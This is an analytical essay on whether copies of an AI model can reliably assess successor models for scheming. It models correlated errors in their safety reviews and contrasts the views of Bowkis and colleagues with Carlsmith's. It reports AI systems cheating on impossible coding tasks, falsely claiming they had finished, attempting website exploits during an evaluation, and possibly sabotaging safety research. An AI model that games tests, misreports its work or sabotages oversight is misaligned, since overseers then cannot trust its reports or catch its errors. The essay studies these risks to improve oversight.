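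Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's to be harder to find, because training selects for work that looks right to reviewers. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as revealing a test to the model taking it by naming a file "scheming_test.py". And agents can produce research faster than people can review it. The paper cites the companies' own tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that models already misreport their work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and 29% of the time GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. People can catch many of these errors now, so the claim that they will become harder to catch is a prediction.

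Suppose Agent N writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. Together they look convincing, but they could all be wrong for the same reason if they depend on the same theory of how models behave. The papers may also share methods, the human reviewers may share biases, and the agents share training data and weights (the numbers inside a model that training sets). An assessment that treats the ten papers as independent will be overconfident even if each paper states its own uncertainty correctly.

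In most sciences, later work would expose the error, but in alignment research the developers might deploy a dangerous system first. The plan also repeats this risk with each generation. If each assessment independently had a 5% chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe successor, the chance of at least one such error in ten generations would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The 5% is invented, but Anthropic has a similar worry about AI that builds its own successors. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes the company as saying that rare cases of misalignment could compound.

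### What the disagreement comes down to

Carlsmith's essay predates this argument by a year but answers part of it. Carlsmith argues that automated researchers only have to match the best human experts at first, and that a plan relying on human researchers also assumes people can recognise good alignment research. Companies need to evaluate AI research in other fields too, so they will put a lot of effort into learning how. But Carlsmith adds that there may be no second chance after a mistaken safety assessment, whereas a mistake in another field may only waste a training run.

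Bowkis and colleagues doubt that success on checkable tasks will carry over to tasks that can't be checked. An agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests very well, but if the tests don't reliably measure honesty, this won't make it a good judge of honesty. They also think experimental work involves more fuzzy judgements than it appears to. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a realistic situation and interpret what the model does.

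The two positions are closer than they look. Carlsmith is more convincing about where to start, because the experiments on evaluation are worth doing whatever the results. Bowkis and colleagues are right that the evidence will still need to be combined at the end, however many experiments are done, and Carlsmith concedes this.

Setting sabotage aside is a simplification, though some evidence supports it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. But their models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, which are now about a year old. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that agents had attempted exploits on its website during another organisation's alignment evaluation.

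Companies already use outside reviewers as one safeguard. When Anthropic published a pilot report in 2025 on the risk that its models would commit sabotage, two outside teams reviewed it, and the company said that some disagreements with them remained unresolved. Readers could at least see that competent people disagreed, whereas reviews written by copies of one model might have produced no disagreement.

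### Five copies review a safety method

In a hypothetical case, a method flags deception by reading a model's internal activity. A well-known paper reports that the method caught 95% of the lies told by small models that the researchers had trained to lie. Many later papers and forum posts repeat the figure. According to one critique, lying on command may look different inside a model from deception that arises on its own. A company asks five copies of a model to review the literature and judge whether the method works well enough to rely on, and all five say yes.

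Suppose a method is as likely to work as not. Each copy of an AI research assistant always approves a method that works, and wrongly approves 20% of methods that don't. One approval then raises the odds that the method works to 1/0.2, or 5 to 1, which is a probability of 83%. If the copies made their mistakes independently, five approvals would raise the odds to 5⁵, or 3,125 to 1.

But the copies' searches are likely to return the same well-known paper and the posts that repeat it, and models tend to give repeated claims more weight. The copies also have the same training. If it leads them to treat a high score on models trained to lie as good evidence, every copy will do so, even if each one reads different papers. Changing the search engine would help with the shared sources but not with the shared training.

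Suppose that something the copies share misleads all five on 15% of failing methods, and that independent mistakes bring each copy's error rate up to the same 20% as before. Five approvals now give odds of about 1/0.15, or 6.7 to 1, that the method works, which is a probability of 87%. The five reports are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred more copies would add almost nothing.

The company then adds the five reports to the library that later agents search. Five new agents read them and approve the method too. With their reports added, the library has ten more documents in favour of the method but no new experiments. The correct odds are still about 6.7 to 1, but an agent that treats the ten approvals as independent will arrive at nearly ten million to one.

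What the first copies happened to read also matters more than it seems at the time. Suppose each of five copies has an independent 30% chance of finding the critique, and any copy that finds it mentions it as a caveat without changing its verdict. If a coordinating agent passes on only the points that most of the five reports share, there is a 67% chance that at least one copy finds the critique but the summary leaves it out. That is the 83% chance that at least one copy finds it, minus the 16% chance that at least three do.

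Later agents that start from this summary will probably agree more than the first copies did, because they have all read the same thing. Someone who tests for run-to-run instability at that stage will find little, even though a different summary could have sent the whole project in another direction.

Researchers have measured some of the steps in this case, but others are inferences:

| Step | Basis |
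|---|---|
| Models give extra weight to repeated claims | Measured, mostly in older or smaller models |
| Runs of one agent choose different sources | Measured in several commercial systems |
| Two runs of one model miss many of the same papers | Measured for GPT-5.4 in one literature review |
| Models match safety researchers' preferences less well than other researchers do | Measured by Baig and colleagues on 92 pairs of proposals |
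| Copies of a model make the same mistakes about whether a safety method works | Inferred by Bowkis and colleagues from shared weights, data and training |
| Later agents build on those mistakes without noticing | Inferred |
| The final safety assessment is overconfident | Inferred |

The result depends heavily on how often the copies make the same mistake. If each copy still had a 20% error rate, but something they share misled all five on only 1% of failing methods, five approvals would be strong evidence, with odds of about 97 to 1. The GPT-5.4 study suggests that shared mistakes are common, but it concerned decisions about which papers to keep for a review, not judgments about whether a method works.

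### When a computer can check the answer

Formal proofs avoid nearly all of these problems because a program called a proof checker can test whether each step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Nobody has to ask who wrote the proof, how many others agree with it or who paid for it. Bowkis and colleagues mention that models sometimes write compelling but false proofs. A checker would reject these once someone had translated them into formal language.

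Run-to-run instability is also harmless, or even useful, when a checker can verify the results. If an AI attempts a proof a hundred times and succeeds once, the checker can identify the successful attempt. But if a hundred runs review a disputed literature and one reaches a different conclusion, no comparable check can show whether that run made a mistake or was the only one to get it right.

A proof checker can't verify that a theorem means what people think it means. Mathematicians had agreed on what the Unique Games Conjecture means long before an AI proved it. Researchers haven't agreed on what would count as deception or as an agent with goals, and Carlsmith classes attempts at a formal definition of agency as conceptual research. A proof that a method detects all deception would be only as useful as its definition of deception.

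Experiments fall in between. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. In the invented case, the five copies could therefore have rerun the well-known paper's analysis instead of trusting the reported 95%. They would probably have got the same figure, but would still have had to judge whether results from a model that lies on command apply to one that deceives for its own reasons.
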